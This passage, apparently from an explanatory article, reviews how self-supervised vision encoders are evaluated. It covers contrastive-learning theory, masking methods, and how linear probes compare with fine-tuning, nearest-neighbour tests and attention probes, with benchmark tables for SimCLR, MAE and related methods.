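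The same pattern appeared in news articles sorted into four topics. An encoder that averages word vectors gave about 90% accuracy with all four kinds of augmentation tested. A transformer trained to match copies of an article with 30% of the words missing reached a very low loss but failed to classify the topics.

### Adding the architecture to the theory

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, accept the objection and include the architecture in the bound. They divide the graph into m groups that the network can tell apart, so that it can output 1 on any one group and 0 on the rest. A group may contain many disconnected clusters if the network can't separate them. Let α now be the probability that two views of an image fall in different groups, and let β measure how hard it is for the network to split a group. For any function the network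 can compute with a linear layer on top, the average squared difference between its outputs on two views of an image is at least β times that between its outputs on two random members of the group. With m features and groups of equal size, the probe's squared error is at most roughly α/β.

One version of Saunshi and colleagues' example has 20 numbers, 3 of which stay fixed. A linear encoder needs only 3 features for a probe to predict any one of the fixed numbers perfectly. An encoder that can compute any function can reach the lowest possible loss with useless features, even if it has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 of them. HaoChen and Ma prove similar results for networks with one ReLU layer and for simple convolutional networks.

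This explains why a weaker encoder can have better features, but the theorem is hard to apply to a real network. It requires exactly as many features as groups, because extra features might represent the wrong things. Applying it also requires knowing which groups the network can tell apart. HaoChen and Ma report that a ResNet-18 could implement only a small number of clusters on CIFAR-10, which fits their assumption.

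Later theoretical work has moved away from special losses. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) covers InfoNCE and finds that the gap between pretraining and downstream performance narrows as the augmentation graph becomes better connected. According to *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026), it is now a standard view that self-supervised losses all recover the same leading eigenvectors, so the differences between them are largely superficial. It also describes bounds by Zhai and colleagues (2024) on a linear probe's error that don't depend on the network's complexity. These bounds don't obviously answer Saunshi and colleagues, because when augmented views never overlap, many sets of eigenvectors qualify equally as the leading ones.

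*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) supports the emphasis on architecture. It shows that for a contrastive encoder to recover all the hidden factors that generated the data, augmentations must be able to change every factor, with small changes more likely than large ones. On artificial data with three hidden coordinates, a plain multilayer network recovered them almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99) when all three could vary. When one was held fixed, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five ways of generating the data, while encoders designed to reverse the generating process still reached at least 0.88. On CIFAR-10, removing cropping widened the gap in linear accuracy between a ResNet-18 and a plain multilayer network, much as Saunshi and colleagues had found.

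### Methods that hide part of the input

Some newer methods train an encoder by hiding part of an image instead of comparing two altered copies. The choice of what to hide then plays the role of the augmentation. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network predicts its own features of the hidden part from the visible part. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, compared masks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

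| What the mask hides | Linear top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Blocks | 64.3 |
| Scattered patches | 40.8 |
| Strips | 40.3 |

The strips covered as much area as the blocks and were just as contiguous, but their content was easier to fill in from their surroundings. Xie and Alanwar argue that when simple local patterns are enough to recover a target, the network can use them as a shortcut and needn't represent anything larger, such as an object. The shortcut depends on the network producing its own targets. With targets from a frozen network, the gap between blocks and scattered patches shrank from 19 points to 1.5, and when the network predicted pixels, the choice of mask made a difference of only 7 points.

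*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) analyses masked autoencoders, which reconstruct masked parts of the input, in a model simple enough to solve. Each data point contains a random amount of one hidden direction, and the label is the sign of that amount. The theory predicts how well pretraining recovers the direction and how accurate a probe on the frozen representation will be. Because the label is defined by the hidden direction, the theory can explain when pretraining finds that structure but not why a real label such as "cat" should match it.

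### What linear accuracy tests

In all of these theories, a linear probe succeeds if the structure that pretraining picks out agrees with the labels. Linear accuracy therefore reflects both the training method and how well the chosen augmentations and labels match. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) shows that the best views depend on the downstream task. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) argues that contrastive features can lack information a task needs because the two views don't share it.

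ImageNet labels can influence even an encoder that never trains on them, because researchers judge augmentations such as SimCLR's colour distortion by linear accuracy on ImageNet. Colour distortion helps with recognising most objects, but it could hurt on tasks such as judging whether fruit is ripe. If two methods use different augmentations, a gap in their ImageNet scores may come from how well each set suits ImageNet's classes, and their ranking could reverse on other labels. A fairer comparison of the losses would train both methods with the same augmentations and architecture, then test them on several sets of labels, including some that depend on what the augmentations change.

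## How linear evaluation compares with fine-tuning and other tests

Linear probes and other tests can rank the same encoders differently. The tests differ mainly in how much of the network trains on the labels.

| Test | What trains on the labels | An encoder scores well if |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Nothing | Images of one class lie close together |
| Linear probe | One linear layer | Flat boundaries separate the classes |
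| Attention probe | A weighting of the image patches, and a linear layer | Some of the patches reveal the class |
| Partial fine-tuning | The last few blocks, and a linear layer | A little more processing separates the classes |
| Fine-tuning on few labels | The whole network | Pretraining makes up for missing labels |
| Fine-tuning on many labels | The whole network | The pretrained weights still help after long training |
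| Detection and segmentation | Usually the whole network, and extra layers | The features show where things are as well as what they are |

### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour test, in which the most similar training images vote on an image's class, has no learning rate or training schedule to tune.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier can succeed where a linear probe fails. Suppose many points lie close to the four corners of the XOR square. Each point's nearest neighbours come from its own corner, so their vote is always right, while no linear probe can classify all four corners correctly. A linear probe can also succeed where nearest neighbours fail. Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another is an unrelated number that varies by hundreds. A linear probe can give the second feature a weight of zero, but the distance between two images depends almost entirely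 on it, so a cat's nearest neighbours are as likely to be dogs as cats.

*Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) gives an example of a probe ignoring unhelpful features. Removing noise related to patch position from the features of several image encoders barely changed their linear accuracy, which the paper attributes to the classifier being trainable.

Linear probes and nearest-neighbour tests don't always use the same features. *What to Hide from Your Students* (2022) points out that in DINO's procedure for ViT-S, the nearest-neighbour test uses only the last layer, so some of the linear probe's higher score may come from the three extra layers it uses.

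### SimCLR on 12 datasets

Chen and colleagues tested their widest SimCLR network on 12 smaller datasets, both by training a linear classifier on frozen features and by fine-tuning all the weights. They compared it with the same architecture trained on the ImageNet labels, and with the same architecture trained from random weights on each dataset.

| Dataset | Linear, SimCLR | Linear, supervised | Fine-tuned, SimCLR | Fine-tuned, supervised | From random weights |
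|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 76.9 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.4 | 56.4 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 65.9 | 64.9 | 68.1 | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| Cars | 60.0 | 68.8 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Aircraft | 61.2 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 84.8 |
| VOC2007 (objects) | 84.2 | 83.8 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 69.4 |
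| DTD (textures) | 78.9 | 78.7 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 64.1 |
| Pets | 89.2 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 93.2 | 82.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 72.5 |
| Flowers | 95.0 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 92.5 |

On Cars, the supervised network is 8.8 points ahead of the self-supervised one on the linear test but 0.7 points behind after fine-tuning. The leader changes on six of the 12 datasets, mostly where the gaps are small. Fine-tuning reduces the average gap from about 2.4 points to 0.6, and leaves the two networks statistically tied on five datasets.

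The gaps shrink because, on some datasets, the labels alone are nearly enough to train the network, as the last column shows. A network that starts from random weights reaches 88.3% on Food, only 1.1 points below SimCLR, and 91.3% on Cars, where supervised pretraining adds just 0.1 points. Fine-tuning on these datasets can therefore hide large differences between pretrained encoders. Pretraining may still save time, since the networks with random weights trained for twice as many steps. On Caltech-101, which has only 30 training images per class, pretraining adds more than 21 points.

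The results also depend on the size of the network. With a standard ResNet-50, the supervised network scored higher than SimCLR on the linear test on all 12 datasets, with a gap of 16.4 points on Cars. After fine-tuning, SimCLR was ahead on three datasets. On Cars, fine-tuned SimCLR scored 91.3%, while a network trained from random weights scored 91.4%.

### Fine-tuning with few labels

Fine-tuning distinguishes encoders better when labels are scarce. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a SimCLR ResNet-50 on 1% of the ImageNet labels, about 13 images per class, and it reached 48.3% top-1 accuracy. A supervised baseline trained on the same share of the labels reached 25.4%. With 10% of the labels, the scores were 65.6% and 56.4%. With all the labels, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 did no better than one trained from scratch, but wider networks benefited from pretraining.

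Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, express this benefit as the number of labels saved. If a fine-tuned network reaches some accuracy with n labels, and a network trained from scratch needs n̂ labels to match it, the utility of pretraining is

U(n) = n̂/n − 1.

Newell and Deng (2020) measure the utility of pretraining by how many labels it saves. If a pretrained network needs 100 labels to match the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on 500 labels, the utility is 4. If pretraining saves no labels, the utility is 0. In their experiments, utility was high with few labels and fell towards zero as labels were added, usually before the accuracy of the network trained from scratch had levelled off. They conclude that pretraining helps mainly by reducing overfitting.

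Fine-tuning can overfit when there are very few labels. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) fine-tuned only the last block of several masked autoencoders. This worked for the smaller encoders, but the largest, ViT-H, scored no better than random guessing in any of the three low-label settings, so the study had to use linear evaluation for that model.

### Masked autoencoders

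The best-known disagreement between linear probing and fine-tuning concerns masked autoencoders. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide a random 75% of an image's patches and run the encoder on the rest. A small decoder network then predicts the pixels of the hidden patches, and the loss is the mean squared error on those patches. They discard the decoder after pretraining.

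The table compares MAE with DINO, MoCo v3 and BEiT, all using ViT-B. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method. BEiT hides patches as MAE does, but predicts a code for each one instead of its pixels. The linear scores come from *Stare at What You See* (2022), which collected them from the original papers, and the other scores come from He and colleagues. Pretraining ranges from 300 passes over ImageNet for MoCo v3 to 1,600 for MAE.

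| Method | Linear, ImageNet (%) | Fine-tuned, ImageNet (%) | Object detection (box AP) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2 | 82.8 | – | – |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| MAE | 68.0 | 83.6 | 50.3 | 48.1 |
| BEiT | 56.7 | 83.2 | 49.8 | 47.1 |

Box AP measures how well the predicted boxes find and outline objects, and mIoU measures how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over classes. Both are measured after fine-tuning the whole network.

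DINO is best on the linear test and worst after fine-tuning. BEiT trails MoCo v3 by 20 points on the linear test, matches it after fine-tuning and beats it at detection. MAE trails MoCo v3 by 8.7 points on the linear test but leads on the other three tests. The fine-tuned ImageNet scores are within 0.8 points of each other, so they are weak evidence for ranking the methods at this model size. With the larger ViT-L, MAE leads MoCo v3 by more, 85.9% to 84.1% on fine-tuned ImageNet and 53.3 to 49.3 at detection.

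He and colleagues also fine-tuned only the last blocks of a ViT-L, keeping the earlier ones frozen. MAE's accuracy was 73.5% with a linear probe, 79.1% after training the feedforward half of the last block, 81.0% after training the whole last block and 84.9% after training all 24 blocks. Some gain would be unsurprising for any encoder, because each block has about 12.6 million weights and the linear layer has one million. But MoCo v3, with the same extra training, fell behind MAE as soon as one block was trainable, despite its higher linear score. With four trainable blocks, it was 2.6 points behind. He and colleagues conclude that MAE's features are less linearly separable but stronger when used by a non-linear classifier.

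The MAE paper attributes the model's low linear score to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in reconstruction. A deeper decoder can take over some of this work. Increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised MAE's linear accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. Fine-tuning can adapt the last layers to recognising objects, whereas a linear probe has to use them as they are.

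Hiding patches doesn't always lead to a low linear score. *Stare at What You See* lists linear scores of 75.4% for MVP and 78.9% for MILAN, two methods that hide patches but also draw on CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions. This suggests that the choice of what to predict matters a great deal, although the captions gave these methods information that MAE didn't have.

*Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) tests a method that combines masking with a contrastive loss. When only one block was fine-tuned, the method scored 2.5 points higher than MAE and 3.8 points higher than MoCo v3, but MoCo v3 did better on linear evaluation.

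### Probes that choose which patches to read

Part of the problem may be how the probe summarises the image. A masked autoencoder's loss applies to individual patches, and *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes the model's features as localised and spread across the patches. Averaging the patch features mixes those from the object with those from the background.

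An attention probe learns how much weight to give each patch. In the version that *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise* describes, a small two-layer network s gives each patch's vector h_i a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a linear classifier reads the weighted sum:

a_i = exp(s(h_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(h_j))

v = Σ_i a_i h_i

class scores = Wv + b

If an object covers 10 of an image's 196 patches, those 10 patches get 5% of the total weight in a plain average. If an attention probe scores them 3 points higher than the rest before the softmax, each gets about 20 times the weight of a background patch, and together they get 52%. The weights depend on the features, so an attention probe isn't linear, even though its last layer is.

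An attention probe also has more parameters than a linear probe. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) puts its attention probe at 2D² + (C + 1)D + C parameters, for D features and C classes. With ViT-L's 1,024 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that would be 3.1 million, about three times as many as a linear probe has.

The bird study offers evidence that size isn't the main reason for the gain. It tested several probes on masked autoencoders for sound recordings. Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer both did poorly on the average of the patches. An attention probe, which could read the patches separately, did notably better. A prototype probe, which compares the patches with learned reference vectors, did better still on the encoders pretrained on bird sounds, with about a fifth of the attention probe's parameters, but the attention probe was better on a general-purpose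 audio encoder.

Davalas, Levantinos and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra*, found the same pattern outside images and sound. They pretrained a masked autoencoder on Raman spectra, which record how materials scatter laser light and help identify them. With their base encoder, the linear probe did worse than fine-tuning on 9 of 11 prediction tasks, and an attention probe beat the linear probe on 10. They conclude that linear evaluation may underestimate what the frozen features contain.

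Attention probes can help other kinds of encoder too. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) compared linear and attention probes on two tests of video action recognition. Attention probes raised the scores of two video encoders and, on average, those of the image encoders DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, so the study made them its default for frozen encoders. Comparing one paper's attention-probe score with another's linear score would be misleading, even if both papers call their results "frozen evaluation".

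### How well linear accuracy predicts fine-tuned accuracy

Newell and Deng tested this on artificial images, which let them make as many labelled examples as they needed. They rendered 3D models of ten kinds of object in 15 datasets that varied in texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting. They pretrained networks with AMDIM, rotation prediction, Contrastive Multiview Coding (CMC) and a variational autoencoder. CMC matches the colour and brightness channels of an image, while a variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. They then tested the networks on classifying objects, estimating their orientation, segmenting images and estimating depth.

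In linear evaluations of object classification on eight of the datasets, using a small ResNet9 network, AMDIM averaged 84.9%, CMC 82.3%, the variational autoencoder 48.8% and rotation prediction 32.5%. Guessing would score 10%. But after fine-tuning for the same task, rotation prediction consistently had higher utility than AMDIM. A network can evidently be a good starting point for training even when a linear probe performs poorly on its features.

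The best method also depended on the task. CMC did best at classification and orientation, rotation prediction at segmentation, and AMDIM at depth. This is good evidence that a single linear evaluation score can't predict performance on every later task, but four methods are too few to estimate how often such predictions fail.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite for SimCLR. When they trained a ResNet-50 for between 50 and 3,200 passes over ImageNet, its linear accuracy was almost linearly related to its accuracy after fine-tuning on a small share of the labels. The two studies are compatible, because Chen and colleagues varied the length of training within one method, while Newell and Deng compared different methods. Longer training that improves a method is likely to raise both scores.

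Changes to the design of one method can still affect its linear and fine-tuned accuracy differently. He and colleagues varied MAE's decoder, prediction target, image augmentation and masking, and described the two accuracies as "largely uncorrelated". Across the 19 distinct settings in their ablation tables, the rank correlation is weak, at about 0.35. Linear accuracy ranges from 59.6% to 73.9%, while fine-tuned accuracy ranges only from 82.8% to 85.4%.

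*Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (2023) compared MAE with two methods that choose the hidden patches less randomly and found only small differences after fine-tuning.

| Method | Linear accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned on all labels (%) | Fine-tuned on 30% of the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 63.7 | 83.26 | 78.95 |
| SemMAE | 65.0 | 83.34 | 79.00 |
| AutoMAE | 66.7 | 83.32 | 79.14 |

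A score of 83.3% on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.17 points, so we can't tell from fine-tuning which method is best. The three-point gain in linear accuracy is progress for someone who plans to fit a linear classifier, but there is little sign that it helps someone who plans to fine-tune.

### When the new data differs from the training data

Fine-tuning usually beats a linear probe when the training and test images come from the same source. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that a linear probe can do better on data from a different source. The proof assumes that the network is linear, the pretrained features are good and the change in the data is large.

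For example, suppose an input has two numbers, x1 and x2, and the value to predict is x1 + x2. The pretrained network has one feature, h = b1·x1 + b2·x2 with b1 = b2 = 1, so h already equals the value to predict. The prediction is v·h, where v is the weight of the new output layer. The only training example is (1, 0) and the test input is (0, 1). The correct answer for both is 1.

A linear probe keeps b1 and b2 fixed and learns v = 1, so it also gets the test input right. Fine-tuning, starting from v = 0, changes both v and b1 until v·b1 = 1. b2 doesn't change, because x2 is 0 in the training example, which makes the gradient for b2 zero. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b1² constant, here at −1, and ends at v = 0.79 and b1 = 1.27. The training answer is right, but the prediction for the test input is v·b2 = 0.79 instead of 1.

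Fine-tuning has adjusted the feature for the kind of input in the training data but not for the other kind, so one output weight no longer suits both. This happens because the output layer starts out wrong, so training changes the feature while the output layer is still learning. If the output weight v starts at 1, the training loss is already zero and training changes nothing.

The study's remedy is therefore to fit a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole network starting from the probe's weights. Real features are never perfect, so fine-tuning can still improve accuracy on familiar data, and the features change less than they would with a random output layer. A linear probe alone is better only if the frozen features are good enough for the new data, which has to be tested.

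### The case for linear evaluation, and the case against it

Linear evaluation takes much less computation than fine-tuning. For each of the 12 datasets, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder with 56 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, using 20,000 batches of 256 images per run. Each encoder therefore processed 287 million images per dataset, counting repeats, with backpropagation each time. Their linear test ran the encoder only once per image.

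Linear evaluation results are also easier to compare because the probe's loss is convex, although the settings described earlier can still change the score. Fine-tuning depends on more training choices. Kaiming He and colleagues report that training a ViT-L from scratch on ImageNet isn't easy, and that their 82.5% accuracy needed strong regularisation. A weaker training recipe for that baseline would have made pretraining look more useful.

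Many people also use encoders frozen. One run of the encoder can supply features for several tasks, and adding a task doesn't change the results of the others. A linear probe tests the encoder in a way that is close to how these people will use it.

The main objection to linear evaluation is that researchers who tune their methods by it will favour features that a linear classifier can read. He and colleagues write that linear probing "misses the opportunity of pursuing strong but non-linear features". In their experiments, changing MAE's prediction target from pixels to codes lowered linear accuracy from 73.5% to 71.6% but raised fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 85.3%. Training without any image alterations lowered linear accuracy by 7.8 points and fine-tuned accuracy by 0.9 points. A researcher looking only at linear accuracy would have rejected the codes and greatly overestimated how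 much the alterations matter for fine-tuning.

Relying on fine-tuning alone would also bias the comparison, because it favours encoders that are good starting points. With plenty of labels, it can give almost the same score to encoders with very different features. The attention probe is a reasonable compromise, since it keeps the encoder frozen and doesn't penalise features for being spread over the patches. It can still miss information that needs further processing, as partial fine-tuning of MAE suggests.

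### Choosing a test

The best test for an encoder that will stay frozen is a linear probe on labels from the intended task, or an attention probe if the finished system can use the patch representations separately. A nearest-neighbour test suits image search, which ranks images by similarity, and collections whose categories change too often to retrain a classifier.

If the encoder will be fine-tuned, the test should fine-tune it on about as many labels as the real task will have. The test should also include a network trained from random weights for comparison, because pretraining may contribute almost nothing to a high score on a dataset like Cars. With only a handful of labels per class, fine-tuning may overfit, so a linear probe is also worth running. For detection and segmentation, neither linear nor fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy is a good substitute for testing on the task itself.

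When an encoder will be used on data from a new hospital, camera or country, the test set should come from that source, and the comparison should include a linear probe, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning that starts from the trained probe.

Researchers developing one method can use linear accuracy for routine decisions, such as how long to train, and then fine-tune the finished versions as a check. To compare a contrastive method with a masked autoencoder, they need to report both linear and fine-tuned accuracy, because which method scores higher can depend on the measure.
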